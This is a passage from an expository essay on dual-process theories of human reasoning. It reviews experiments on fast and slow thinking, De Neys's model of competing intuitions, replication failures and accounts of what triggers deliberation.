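The experiment also included a control group who worked at their own pace. Earlier researchers had compared fast thinking with either slow thinking or a control group, but they had not tested whether telling people to slow down helps. Lawson and colleagues found clear evidence that hurrying hurt performance, but only equivocal evidence that slowing down improved it slightly. One reason may be that extra thought is of little use to people who don't know the rule they need. To measure whether participants knew the rule, the experimenters also asked questions with no tempting wrong answer. In one, Sally owns a car, and participants rank how likely it is to have Bluetooth speakers, to be green, and to be green with Bluetooth speakers. Someone who gets this wrong is unlikely to solve the Linda problem by thinking longer.

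Financial incentives seem to have a similar limit. Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered people in Nairobi the equivalent of a month's salary for correct answers. They took much longer than usual, but improved appreciably only on Frederick's test, from about 35 to 48 percent correct. Most people know the arithmetic for at least one of its questions, so effort can help them on that test.

Time pressure has even less effect on cooperation, although David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in 2012 that people are more generous when they decide quickly. Their participants chose how much money to put into a common fund, which the experimenters increased and shared equally among them. Each person earned most by contributing nothing, but the group earned most if everyone contributed everything. In one experiment, some people had to decide within ten seconds and others had to wait at least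 that long.

In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated that experiment following a preregistered plan. When they counted everyone, the hurried participants contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the others, which is practically no difference. When they excluded people who had missed the time limits, as the original study had done, the hurried participants contributed about 10 points more. But excluding people undoes the random assignment, because those who manage to decide within ten seconds may be the ones who meant to be generous anyway. The first analysis is therefore the better test. A later meta-analysis by Rand found that favouring intuition over deliberation raised cooperative choices by 3.1 percentage points on average. Even if an effect of that size is real, deliberation can account for only a small part of people's selfishness.

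### Asking the same question twice

Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced a more direct test in 2011. In the two-response method, people answer a problem with the first thing that comes to mind, and then see it again and think for as long as they like. Thompson and colleagues found that people hardly ever changed their answers. But they had only told participants to be quick, and some may have deliberated before giving the first answer. Bago and De Neys tried to prevent this in four experiments with about 100 people each. With a time limit, a trial went like this:

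1. The screen shows that a study contains engineers and boxers.
2. Two seconds later, it adds that one of the people in the study is strong.
3. After another two seconds the numbers appear, 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and the participant has three seconds to click on the group to which the person more likely belongs.
4. The participant rates their confidence in the answer from 0 to 100.
5. The problem appears again, and the participant gives a final answer and a second confidence rating, with no time limit.

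The word "strong" suggests a boxer, but there are 199 engineers for every boxer, so a strong person is more likely to be an engineer unless strength is at least 199 times as common among boxers. Psychologists call each profession's share of the group its base rate. Participants also judged syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Half of the problems of each type were conflict problems, in which the tempting answer was wrong, as in the engineer and boxer problem. In the other half, the tempting answer was correct, as it would be with 995 boxers and 5 engineers.

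To set the time limit, Bago and De Neys had a separate group of people read the problems and click on an answer at random. This took them 2.9 seconds on average for the base-rate problems and 2.6 seconds for the syllogisms, so three seconds leaves almost no time to do anything but read. In two of the experiments, participants also had to remember a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid while they gave their first answer. One experiment combined the dots with the time limit. These are the average results for the conflict problems across all four experiments:

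| First answer | Final answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Correct | Correct | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Correct | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Correct | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The top row fits the default-interventionist model, since people were most often wrong at first and stayed wrong. The second row counts against exclusivity, because 74.8 percent of the correct final answers on the base-rate problems and 87.6 percent on the syllogisms had been correct from the start. People rarely corrected themselves, and they took longer over the final answer when they did. They corrected about 15 percent of their wrong first answers to base-rate problems and about 11 percent of those to syllogisms.

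People were right both times at least as often with the time limit and the dots as without them. On the syllogisms, the rate rose from 35 percent when participants had only been told to be quick to 50 percent when they had both the limit and the dots. If deliberation were producing these answers, one would expect the rate to fall.

A more serious worry is that people were guessing their first answers. Each problem had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time, which is close to the 46 percent of first answers that were right on the conflict syllogisms. Bago and De Neys reply that guessing would also have been right only half the time on the problems without a conflict, but there about 93 percent of first answers were right for base rates and 77 percent for syllogisms. So people were not guessing all the time, but they may have been guessing some of the time.

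Guessing could explain roughly a quarter of the correct first answers to conflict problems on base rates, and as many as half on syllogisms. This estimate assumes that people guess on a certain share of trials and otherwise give the tempting answer. Guessing would then produce as many correct answers to conflict problems as wrong answers to no-conflict problems. First answers to no-conflict problems were wrong about 8 percent of the time for base rates and 23 percent for syllogisms, while first answers to conflict problems were correct 33 and 46 percent of the time. Individuals were fairly consistent from one problem to the next, which is some further evidence against guessing.

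The base-rate result has a different weakness. The group sizes are very unequal and appear last, and a participant who clicks on the larger group will be right without thinking about probability.

Other problems have given similar results. *The Smart System 1* (2019) reports seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem, in which people who settled on the correct answer, 5 cents, had often given it at once. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* extends the method to simpler tasks such as the Stroop task, where people see a word like "red" in blue ink and have to name the colour of the ink. Since people can't help reading the word, psychologists had assumed that they must suppress it to name the colour. Participants had three-quarters of a second to give their first answer while remembering six digits. Again, those whose final answer was correct had often given the same answer the first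 time.

The method also suggests another explanation for the link between cognitive ability and correct answers. People with more cognitive capacity may do better mainly because their intuitions are better. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found that capacity correlated at 0.44 with giving a correct first answer and at only 0.22 with correcting a wrong one. *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018) also supports this explanation. When high-capacity people had to answer according to their beliefs, statistical information interfered with their answers, while low-capacity people had more trouble ignoring their beliefs. Perhaps the high-capacity group had used the rules of probability so often that the rules had become automatic, as Stanovich says can happen with any sound rule.

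Frederick and Andrew Meyer accept that some people solve the bat and ball problem without reflection, but doubt that most correct answers come about this way. In 2023 they published 59 studies of the problem with more than 73,000 participants. Nick Byrd notes in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that almost half of the online participants still answered 10 cents after the experimenters told them it was wrong. In Byrd's own research, people think aloud as they work. He found that the rate of correct but unreflective answers ranged from about 20 to 80 percent on different problems, with the higher rates on the bat and ball. Thinking aloud is a useful check on the two-response method because the experimenter does not have to decide how many seconds an intuition takes.

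### Noticing a conflict

People who answer a problem incorrectly might still sense that something is wrong. Psychologists study this by comparing two versions of a problem. For example, a small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100, nine of them red. You draw one marble without looking and win a prize if it is red. Your chance of winning is 10 percent with the small tray and 9 percent with the large one, but many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles.

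In the control version, the large tray has 11 red marbles, so it has both more red marbles and a higher proportion of them. Someone who chooses the large tray by considering only the number of red marbles should find the two versions equally easy. The studies De Neys reviews generally find that people who get such problems wrong take longer over the conflict version and are less confident in their answers, often even under time pressure or cognitive load. In *Fast and slow thinking*, Bago, Frey and colleagues recorded the brain's electrical activity while people solved base-rate problems and found that it responded to the conflict at an early stage.

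These findings count against exclusivity because people who had never considered the proportions would have no reason to doubt their answers. But doubt is weaker evidence than a correct first answer, because a person can sense that two considerations conflict without having worked out which tray is better. The averages also don't show that everyone who errs feels doubt.

Some studies have found no sign that people who choose the tempting answer also sense the correct one. In 2016 Eoin Travers and colleagues tracked people's mouse movements as they chose between answers to problems like the bat and ball. People who chose the correct answer tended to move towards the tempting one first, but people who chose the tempting answer showed no such pull towards the correct one. The default-interventionist model predicts this order of events, so the disagreement is about more than whether a particular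 measure is sensitive enough.

### Moral dilemmas

Greene applied dual-process theory to moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save five. Utilitarians judge the act by its consequences and may approve of it, while deontologists hold that killing an innocent person is wrong even if it saves others. In Greene's theory, people intuitively recoil from the killing and must deliberate to reach the utilitarian answer.

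An early result supporting dual-process theory, described in Koop's *An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions* (2013), was that cognitive load slowed utilitarian choices but had no effect on the speed of deontological ones. Results with the two-response method have been less favourable. *The intuitive greater good* (2019) describes four studies in which people judged dilemmas first under time pressure and load, then without either. Those who gave a utilitarian answer after deliberating had already given it the first time "in the vast majority of cases".

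In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Białek and De Neys (2017) asked whether people who refuse to sacrifice one person to save five are still sensitive to the number of lives. A control dilemma for testing this asks whether to kill five people to save one, where deontological and utilitarian reasoning both lead to refusal. According to De Neys, people who refuse the original sacrifice (the deontological answer) tend to show more doubt there than in the reversed version, as do people who get the marble problem wrong.

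In 2017, however, Bertram Gawronski and colleagues found that cognitive load makes people more reluctant to act but does not make them less sensitive to consequences, according to the course notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*. In most of these moral dilemmas, the deontological choice is to do nothing, so someone who is just reluctant to act will look like a deontologist. This could explain some of the early support for Greene's theory.

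The finding that load makes people avoid acting also seems to conflict with the two-response results, because it implies that people should give fewer utilitarian answers the first time than the second. According to the notes, the two findings cannot both be right, and the studies may test too many assumptions at once. But the conflict may be less severe, since a small shift towards inaction is compatible with most people giving the same answer twice.

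Experiments have also challenged other predictions of Greene's theory. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues found no effect of time pressure or cognitive load on moral judgement. *Bright mind, moral mind?* reports three studies in which intelligence was unrelated to utilitarian choices. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for a choice made people more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. If deliberation favoured utilitarian answers, we would expect it to make people more sensitive to consequences.

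In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene concedes that De Neys has a compelling case and that these dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks, mainly because of studies of people with brain damage, that they set an emotional response against a rational one, but on this view the rational response may be just as quick. This is a substantial retreat, though it leaves a theory worth testing.

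### Whether the quick answers are logical

Psychologists who accept these results often speak of "logical intuitions". Some of the evidence for them comes from people who were not trying to be logical. In 2011 Simon Handley and colleagues asked participants to judge only whether a conclusion was believable. In an argument of the sort they used, all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow. People were slower and made more mistakes when a believable conclusion did not follow or an unbelievable one did.

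In 2022, Omid Ghasemi and colleagues tested whether logic itself interfered with judgements of belief. They added arguments whose premises do not settle whether the conclusion is true, and varied how strong these arguments appeared. Apparent strength interfered with judgements of belief as much as real validity did. Participants seemed to respond to some feature of an argument's structure that usually accompanies validity. The same year, Constantin Meyer-Grant and colleagues re-examined a finding that people like a statement slightly more when it follows logically from the ones before it. They traced the effect to the wording of the arguments in the earlier experiments.

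Exclusivity still fails despite these criticisms, because people do reach the correct answer quickly, but the criticisms make those quick answers less impressive. A person who follows a surface cue will go wrong when the cue suggests a different answer from the correct one. This would happen in the base-rate problem if the larger group were only slightly larger and the description much more informative. It is harder to think of a surface cue that leads to 5 cents, although someone who has seen the puzzle before may remember the answer. Experiments that vary the cue and the correct answer independently would show how far these intuitions extend.

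Defenders of exclusivity can also argue that participants deliberated a little before giving their first answers. De Neys admits that nobody can rule this out, because dual-process theory does not specify how short a deadline or how heavy a load prevents deliberation. Exclusivity therefore cannot be strictly refuted. But the early studies in its favour relied on the same constraints, usually one at a time. If a ten-second limit was short enough to hinder deliberation in a 2005 study, it is odd to object that three seconds plus a memory task leaves too much room for it. The objection also undermines the usual explanation of bias. If people can deliberate successfully in three seconds with their working memory occupied, it is no longer clear why so many of them fail when they have unlimited time.

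A more promising defence distinguishes generating an answer from selecting it. Intuition might bring both 10 cents and 5 cents to mind, and people might then need deliberation to choose 5. In *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, Dewey argues that the case against exclusivity is weaker when the assumption is about selection. She accepts that psychologists have often been wrong about which answers people select by intuition, and recommends saying only that some answers are more likely than others to come from deliberation. She thinks researchers need some such classification. To compare brain activity during intuition and deliberation, for example, they must first decide which answers came from which.

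In *Computational models of dual system reasoning*, Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025) use models to examine whether people decide differently when giving their final answer than when giving their first. They treat a decision as a race between two counters, one collecting evidence for the correct answer and the other for the wrong one. The first counter to reach a boundary determines the answer. The simplest of their six models uses the same settings for the first and final answers. The others allow settings to change, such as the rate at which evidence accumulates or the position of the boundary.

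The simplest model fit about 70 percent of individuals best. A minority were better fit by a model in which the boundary for the second answer depends on confidence in the first. The majority result agrees with Forst and Glöckner's finding that people who deliberated over stocks used the same procedure as people who did not. The results are preliminary, and Purcell and colleagues are still checking how well their method recovers a model's settings from its output. People in two-response experiments also change their answers so rarely that a separate correction process, if there is one, would leave little evidence in the data.

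### What failed to replicate

The size and timing of effects in reasoning experiments cast doubt on exclusivity. A more basic problem is that other researchers could not reproduce some of the popular evidence for fast and slow thinking. The best-known case is the social priming in Kahneman's 2011 book. In an experiment that Bargh and colleagues published in 1996, students made sentences from jumbled words, and those whose words suggested old age then walked more slowly down the corridor. Kahneman told readers that "disbelief is not an option" for results like these.

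In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment, timing the walking with infrared sensors, and found no effect. In a second experiment, participants walked more slowly only when the experimenters expected them to. Kahneman wrote to priming researchers that year, warning of a "train wreck" unless they checked one another's results.

In 2017, Kahneman publicly accepted a criticism by Ulrich Schimmack and colleagues of the studies in his chapter on priming. They argued that the studies had succeeded too often. Experiments with few participants will often miss a real but modest effect, so a long run of them that all succeed suggests that researchers left failures unpublished or were flexible in how they analysed their data. Kahneman noted the irony that his first paper with Tversky had been about researchers' tendency to trust small samples. He still believed that priming can influence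 what people do, but no longer thought the effects were as large or as robust as he had made them appear.

Large replications have also found little evidence for ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so exerting it leaves less for the next task. In the experiment that made the idea popular, people who had to eat radishes while resisting chocolate gave up sooner on an unsolvable puzzle. Kahneman used the idea to help explain why System 2 is lazy. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested it on more than 2,000 people with a common procedure. The difference between the depleted group and the control group was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. A second project with 36 laboratories, published in 2021, found a difference of 0.06.

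The main experiments on reasoning depend on neither ego depletion nor priming. Many of them use cognitive load, in which people remember a pattern of dots while they reason, whereas in a depletion experiment they finish one demanding task before starting the next. Working memory can be limited at any given moment even if there is no supply of effort that runs down over an hour. So System 2 can still be defined as thinking that uses working memory, but without ego depletion there is one fewer explanation of why people so often fail to use it.

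## What makes people stop and think

If the capacity for mental effort does not run out, something else must determine when people use it. Two cases that Kahneman mentions are easy to explain. People stop and think when no answer comes to mind, as with 17 × 24, and when something surprises them. In an example from De Neys, you hear that a new colleague is called Sue and expect a woman, then someone mentions that Sue is a man. The surprise makes you wonder whether you misheard the name.

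The student who thinks of 10 cents is a harder case. An answer has come to mind, and nobody has told them it is wrong. If exclusivity holds, meaning that only deliberation can produce the answer 5 cents, the student has nothing to compare with 10 cents until they have deliberated, so the comparison can't be what starts the deliberation. Single-process theorists face the same puzzle, since people with only one kind of thinking would still have to put more effort into some problems than others. So does anyone who designs a cascade, in which a process that needs little computation handles every input and passes only some to one that needs more.

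### Five attempts at a switch

De Neys examines and rejects five explanations that dual-process theorists have offered for what triggers System 2. In the most common one, System 2 monitors System 1's answers and steps in when they conflict with its own. But System 2 must already be running to have an answer of its own.

Kahneman and others suppose that System 2 always runs at low effort, and works harder when a light check finds a problem. De Neys objects that if the check can produce the better answer, nobody needs hard thinking to get it, and people with little cognitive capacity should do as well as anyone else. If it can't, he argues, it has nothing to compare the intuition with, so it can't find a problem.

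The dilemma is incomplete because people can find out that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Adding up the two prices is enough to rule out 10 cents, and it is easier than doing the algebra. So an easy check could catch some errors that only harder thinking can correct. But almost any student can do that sum, so those who write "10 cents" presumably don't try it. We still need to know why only some people check.

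Another proposal adds a System 3, which automatically compares the outputs of the other two systems and triggers more deliberation when they differ. This still doesn't explain what starts System 2, because even an automatic comparison requires an answer from it.

Epstein's theory doesn't need a switch to start slow thinking, because both systems are always running. De Neys objects that people would then waste effort deliberating about what half of $100 is. When the two systems disagree, a person must either wait for the slow answer and lose the advantage of having a fast one, or act before knowing whether the fast answer was wrong. Acting first is not so bad when a mistake is easy to undo, but people would still waste effort on deliberation they don't need.

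The last solution is to deny that people ever switch to deliberation on their own. On this view, people deliberate when they have no intuition or when someone tells them to, and otherwise go with their intuitive answer. De Neys accepts that this is coherent, and it explains why people make mistakes. However, some people give the right answer without any prompting. If only deliberation can produce that answer, they must have switched on their own.

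### Competing intuitions

De Neys's own solution makes the switch an intuitive process, which requires no deliberation, and lets intuition supply both of the competing answers. In the problem with the two trays of marbles, the number of red marbles suggests the large tray, while the proportions suggest the small one. Most adults have had years of practice with fractions, so the small tray may also come to mind without deliberation.

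Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, which rises, peaks and fades over time. The peak depends on how firmly experience has tied the answer to that feature of the problem. If the two strengths are *I*₁ and *I*₂, the person's uncertainty is

*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

where the vertical bars mean the size of the difference, whichever intuition is stronger. The closer the two strengths are, the higher the uncertainty. When *U* reaches a threshold, *d*, the person starts to deliberate.

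De Neys does not give a value for *d*, so suppose it is 0.7. If the intuition for the large tray has a strength of 0.8 and the one for the small tray 0.3, then *U* = 1 − (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.5. This is below the threshold, so the person chooses the large tray without further thought. If the strengths are 0.8 and 0.6, *U* is 0.8 and the person deliberates.

Deliberation then changes the strengths of the two intuitions, which can either end it or prolong it. If someone suppresses the weaker intuition from 0.6 to 0.2, *U* falls to 0.4, so they stop deliberating and give the answer the stronger intuition favors. In this case that answer is wrong, which can happen because the model doesn't assume that thinking helps. If the person instead looks for reasons to choose the large tray and finds none, the strength of that intuition might fall from 0.8 to 0.65. The two intuitions would then be closer in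 strength, *U* would rise to 0.95, and the person would keep thinking.

The model explains why people can doubt a wrong answer and still give it. In the control version of the marble problem, both considerations favour the large tray. If they produce a single intuition with a strength of 0.8, *U* is only 0.2. In the conflict version, a weak rival intuition with a strength of 0.3 raises *U* to 0.5, so people should be slower and less confident, as experimenters have found. But *U* is still below the threshold, so they give the wrong answer anyway.

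However, the formula has a flaw. It gives *U* = 1 when two intuitions are equally strong, but also when they are equally weak or when there are none. A juror torn between two compelling stories would have the same uncertainty as someone asked for the capital of a country they have never heard of. De Neys recognises the problem with weak intuitions and suggests multiplying *U* by both strengths, so that conflicts between strong intuitions produce a higher value. The table compares the two versions.

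| Situation | *I*₁ | *I*₂ | *U* | *U* × *I*₁ × *I*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear favourite | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Close rivals | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| Two strong, equal rivals | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Two weak, equal rivals | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| One weak intuition | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| No intuition | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The new version separates strong conflicts from weak ones, but it gives zero whenever a person has one intuition or none. Nobody would then deliberate about 17 × 24, which was supposed to be the easy case to explain. It seems one number can't measure both conflict and ignorance. They also call for different kinds of thinking, choosing between good answers in the first case and producing an answer in the second.

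A similar problem arises when a person has more than two intuitions. De Neys considers measuring uncertainty by how much their strengths vary, but strengths of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 have the same standard deviation as 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and only the second set makes the choice hard. The gap in strength between the two strongest intuitions would be a better measure.

De Neys calls this a working model, and most of these details are open to revision. A more serious limitation is that the model includes no independent way to measure how strong each intuition is. If a researcher infers that two intuitions were close in strength because someone hesitated, the closeness can't also explain the hesitation. Training might offer a way to avoid this circularity. If practice with proportions strengthens the intuition for the small tray, then people with a little practice should deliberate more than people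 with none, because their intuitions are closer in strength, and people with a lot of practice should again deliberate less. De Neys mentions some promising training studies, but says there is still little direct evidence that correct intuitions come from practice.

### The feeling of rightness

Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, object that De Neys ignores an existing answer to his question. Rakefet Ackerman and Thompson had proposed that an intuitive answer comes with a feeling of rightness, and that people are more likely to deliberate when the feeling is weak. This feeling is metacognitive, meaning it is about one's own thinking, like the sense that a name is on the tip of your tongue. As *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* describes their theory, people monitor their chances of success in the background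 before, during and after work on a problem, and adjust their effort in response.

An answer tends to feel right when it comes to mind quickly. According to *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, this feeling depends on how long people take to think of the answer, not how long they take to give it. The usual explanation is that quick answers seem easy. People may infer that an answer was easy from how fast it came, or they may sense the ease directly, in which case speed only accompanies it. The paper's experiments can't separate these possibilities, because the interventions came only after participants had thought of an answer.

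De Neys grants that when only one intuition comes to mind, the feeling of rightness serves the same function as his uncertainty, and he suggests combining the two accounts. But an important difference is that a person can notice that an answer came slowly even if no other answer has occurred to them. This weakens De Neys's argument that exclusivity leaves people with no reliable way to switch to deliberation, since the slowness of an answer could make someone check it, even if only deliberation could replace it.

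De Neys could reply that ease is an unreliable guide. The wrong answer "10 cents" comes to mind very easily, which may be why it feels right to so many people. But people are unreliable at noticing when they should think harder, so a theory of how they notice may need an unreliable signal.

One could test the two accounts against each other with problems that easily bring two answers to mind at once. If only ease matters, people should feel sure of whichever answer they pick, but if De Neys is right, they should hesitate. Even if they did hesitate, defenders of the feeling of rightness could say that conflict also weakens that feeling, which would make the two accounts hard to tell apart.

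Most evidence on these feelings is correlational. People who feel less sure of an answer think about it for longer, but a hard problem could cause both. *What makes us think it through* reports four preregistered experiments, with about 1,200 participants, that changed people's confidence directly. Participants worked on bat-and-ball or base-rate problems, and the experimenters varied the feedback they got on their performance. In the first two experiments, participants answered each problem once. Negative feedback made them less confident and slower than positive feedback or no feedback did.

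The other two studies used the two-response method. Negative feedback again lowered confidence, and it made people take longer over the second answer and change their first answer more often. The experimenters also measured people's confidence straight after the first, timed answer, before they could deliberate. The less confident people were, the longer they then thought and the more often they changed their answer.

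Because the experimenters controlled the feedback, these studies show that negative feedback causes people to deliberate more. They are less conclusive about whether it does so by lowering confidence, since people who hear that they are doing badly may also try harder out of embarrassment or decide that the problems must contain a trick. The link between confidence after the first answer and later revision fits the idea that confidence is the cause, but this evidence is only correlational.

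### Doubt as an emotion

Being unsure of an answer can be unpleasant, and some psychologists think this unpleasantness makes people deliberate. Cortial, Prado and Caparos (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual‐Process Reasoning*, argue that theories of how people experience rightness, error and uncertainty have not taken the emotional side of these experiences seriously enough. In their view, doubt is an emotion related to confusion and anxiety. It arises when an intuition fails to deal with a situation, and people deliberate to get rid of the doubt.

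"Reasoning does hurt", published in *Thinking & Reasoning*, reports two experiments, which Petrova (2026) describes in *Why thinking hard feels bad*. In the first, several hundred people had ten seconds to judge whether the conclusion of each syllogism followed from its premises. After each judgment, they rated how blocked and confused they had felt and how unpleasant the syllogism had been to think about, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score for doubt. When logic conflicted with what participants already believed, they made more errors and reported much more doubt. Those who reported more doubt were also more anxious at the end of the experiment.

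The second experiment used the two-response method. After giving their first answer in under three seconds, participants rated their doubt and said how calm or restless they felt. Conflict problems again produced more doubt, and also more restlessness. The more doubt people felt, the longer they spent on the second answer, the more often they changed their minds, and the more likely they were to say they had reflected.

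The amount of doubt also seemed to affect how people thought. Those with mild doubt tended to think briefly and keep their first answer, apparently looking for reasons to support it. Those with strong doubt thought for much longer and often changed their answer. De Neys's model could explain this. If *U* is only just above the threshold, one weak argument for the favoured answer may be enough to bring it back down, but the person has to do more to stop doubting when *U* is far above it.

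These results show that doubt and deliberation go together, but not that the emotion causes the deliberation, since difficult problems might produce both. The doubt score also includes being blocked and confused, which a person could report calmly, so it doesn't separate an unpleasant feeling from recognizing that a problem is hard. The researchers measured bodily arousal by asking people how they felt, not by recording skin or pupil responses. Petrova notes that they acknowledge this limitation and have tested only one type of problem.

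A better test would change the feeling while keeping the problem the same. For example, experimenters could tell some participants that a noise in the room makes people uneasy. If they blamed their discomfort on the noise and deliberated less than the others about the same problems, that would suggest the feeling itself makes people think.

If the emotional account is right, a person who thinks to escape a bad feeling will be satisfied with anything that removes it, and a poor excuse may do that as well as a correct answer.

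### Whether thinking is worth it

De Neys compares a conflict between intuitions to a choice of desserts. Someone who loves ice cream and dislikes cupcakes chooses at once, while someone who likes both equally has to think about it. But uncertainty about what to choose isn't always a reason to deliberate, because a person who really likes both equally has little to gain from thinking and might as well toss a coin.

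People can also be very uncertain and still decline to think. In *Deliberation is (probably) triggered and sustained by multiple mechanisms*, Pennycook (2023) gives the example of someone who decides not to attempt an excessively complicated problem. He concludes that uncertainty is probably only one of several factors that encourage or discourage deliberation.

Some of these factors appear in theories that treat effort as a kind of spending. Sirota, Juanchich and Holford (2023), in *Rationally Irrational*, apply one such theory, the expected value of control, to reasoning errors. For a given amount of effort, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and subtracts the cost of the effort:

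expected value = Σ (probability of outcome × value of outcome) − cost of effort

People should make an effort when making it is worth more to them than not making it. If a correct answer is worth £1 to you, and thinking would raise your chance of getting it from 40 to 70 percent, thinking gains you 30p on average. Thinking is then worthwhile if you would make the effort for less than that. A reward can't make up for a lack of ability. In Sirota and colleagues' example, ice cream may persuade an eight-year-old to correct her multiplication, but it won't get her to correct her calculus. It may not be enough for the multiplication either if there are too many problems.

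To test the theory, Sirota and colleagues had people answer trick questions similar to the bat-and-ball problem and then unexpectedly gave them the same questions again. In the first experiment, the average participant corrected 13 percent of their errors with no help or incentive. The average was 16 percent for people who earned 10p for each correct answer, 23 percent for people who saw a hint naming the most common wrong answer, and 27 percent for people who had both. The effect of the money was statistically significant but very small (Cohen's *f* = 0.07, against 0.22 for the hint). Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the money made no difference to people's confidence.

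In the next two experiments, people received the right answer and an explanation before their second attempt. In the second experiment, participants corrected 95 percent of their errors when changing an answer took no extra work, but only 85 percent when each change required sorting ten words by their numbers of letters and vowels. In the third, the figures were 95 and 84 percent, and a payment of 20p per correction brought the lower rate up to 94 percent. So some people knowingly left errors in place because correcting them was not worth the effort.

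Most people did the sorting task even without the 20p, which suggests that they cared about being right. In a separate check, 68 percent chose an option that involved the task when it also let them give a correct answer, compared with only 21 percent when they had no particular reason to choose it.

In these two experiments, though, the participants already had the right answer and were deciding whether to make the effort of sorting, not of thinking. The fourth experiment is closer to ordinary reasoning. After a rushed first attempt, people had 40 seconds to divide between retrying a problem they had got wrong and counting the *A*s on a page of letters. The experimenters paid some of them for the reasoning and others for the counting. Over the five experiments, with 5,908 participants, rewards made people more likely to correct their errors and disincentives made them less likely.

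It is less clear how much this explains about everyday errors. In the second experiment, some participants got no feedback on their first answers. Those who left an error uncorrected mostly said that their answer had not been wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated this reason at about 6 and the effort of correcting the answer at only about 2. Lack of time and effort became the main reasons only when people knew that they were wrong and had to do the chore. So people usually seem to leave errors uncorrected because they haven't noticed them. Time and effort could still matter earlier, since people who don't think an answer is worth checking won't find out that it is wrong.

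A version of the switching puzzle also applies to cost-benefit theories. To know whether thinking about a problem is worthwhile, a person would need to know how much it would improve their answer, and they can't know that without thinking. They would have to rely on a quick estimate, such as a memory of how much thinking helped with similar problems.

De Neys would like to include costs in his model, because people eventually give up on problems they can't solve. He suggests that both intuitions might weaken over time, which would lower the uncertainty. But this doesn't work with his original formula. If strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 halve to 0.4 and 0.3, the gap between them shrinks and *U* rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so the person would become less able to stop. The suggestion does work with the version that multiplies *U* by both strengths, where the result falls from 0.38 to 0.11, but that version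 has the problem with ignorance. His other suggestion, adding a separate cost term to the formula, seems better.

### Habit and planning

Neuroscientists have studied a similar choice in rats. In a typical experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then go to a food tray for a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets unappealing by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the food with illness. When the rats get the lever back, it no longer delivers food, so they can't learn anything new by pressing it. Moderately trained rats press much less than before, but extensively trained rats keep pressing even though they no longer want the food.

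*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains this as a competition between two ways of estimating an action's value. Planning works forward step by step: pressing the lever releases a pellet, the pellet will be in the tray, and the pellet is now disgusting. Habit relies on a stored number that summarises how well the action has turned out in the past. The number is easy to look up, but it contains no information about the particular food, so it doesn't change when the food loses its appeal.

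Each method's estimate also has a variance, which measures how uncertain it is, and the animal uses the estimate with the smaller variance. Suppose habit puts the value of pressing the lever at 0.9 with a variance of 0.01, and planning puts it at 0.2 with a variance of 0.02. The rat will act on the habit estimate, even if the planning estimate is correct. This uncertainty is different from risk. If the rat knows that a lever gives a reward half the time, the outcome is risky even though the estimate is certain.

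Planning works better early in training because it makes better use of experience. A single discovery about the food immediately changes the estimate for every action that leads to it, while the stored values used by habit change only gradually. But each step of planning can introduce error, and practice doesn't remove this source of error. Looking up a stored value avoids those steps, so with enough training, habit gives the more certain estimate for pressing the lever, which is two steps away from the food.

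The theory also explains when habits fail to form. Going to the tray is only one step from the food, so planning should remain the better guide. Rats do seem to stay sensitive to the food's value at that step, although Daw and colleagues say the evidence for this is weaker. When rats can press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, their experience is spread over more actions, and they keep adjusting to the food's value even after long training. In other experiments, rats with damage to part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, never formed the habit, while rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex behaved habitually even after moderate training. Daw and colleagues reproduced the main behavioural pattern in simulations, but they were explaining existing results and did not aim to match the exact numbers.

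In Daw and colleagues' account, habit and planning pursue the same goal, and relying on habit is often the best way to reach it. They contrast this with the idea that impulsive or emotional responses interfere with a more rational system. Habit and planning correspond only roughly to intuition and deliberation, since a person can have an intuition about a problem they have never met before.

Daw and colleagues also use a different kind of uncertainty from De Neys. His *U* is high when two answers are equally strong, while theirs depends on how precise two estimates are. A rat that has learned that two levers are equally good would have a high *U*, but it could be certain of both values and have no need to plan.

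The basic theory's solution to the switching puzzle has the same weakness as Epstein's. Both methods produce an estimate before the animal chooses between them, so it has already done the planning by the time it decides to rely on habit. Daw and colleagues suggest that an animal could avoid this by planning one step at a time and using stored values for whatever lies beyond the last step. Before each further step, it would weigh the time or energy the step would probably take against the chance of making a better choice. A chess player does something similar when they look three moves ahead and then judge the resulting position by feel. They can decide whether a fourth move is worth working out without knowing how the game would end, but they need some sense of how far to trust their feeling about the position.

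## Judging by feeling: the affect heuristic

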